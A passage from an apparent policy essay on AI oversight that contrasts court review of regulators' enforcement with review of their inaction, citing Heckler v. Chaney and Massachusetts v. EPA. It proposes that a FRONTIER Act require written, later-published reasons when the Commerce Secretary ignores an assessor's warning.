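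Courts protect developers from an abusive authority better than they protect the public from an inactive one. A developer can challenge a fine or an order and demand to see the evidence, although the challenge may come too late if the authority acts first. Bullock complains that Anthropic received no due process before the June export controls, which relied on powers that Congress did not design for AI. When an authority decides not to punish a company, American courts usually won't interfere. The Supreme Court established this presumption against review in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), a case in which prisoners had asked the FDA to act against the drugs used in executions.

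Courts are more willing to review a refusal to make a rule. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency's reasons for declining to regulate greenhouse gases from cars were inadequate. The agency had to reconsider and give reasons based on the statute.

Congress could require an AI authority to give similar reasons when it does nothing. The July FRONTIER Act, for example, would let the Commerce Secretary ignore an assessor's warning without explanation. The bill could require the Secretary to send written reasons to a congressional committee within 14 days and publish them later without sensitive details. Some delay in publication would be fair to a developer that turned out to have done nothing wrong. The Secretary could still decide not to act, but would have to sign an explanation that investigators could read after an accident.
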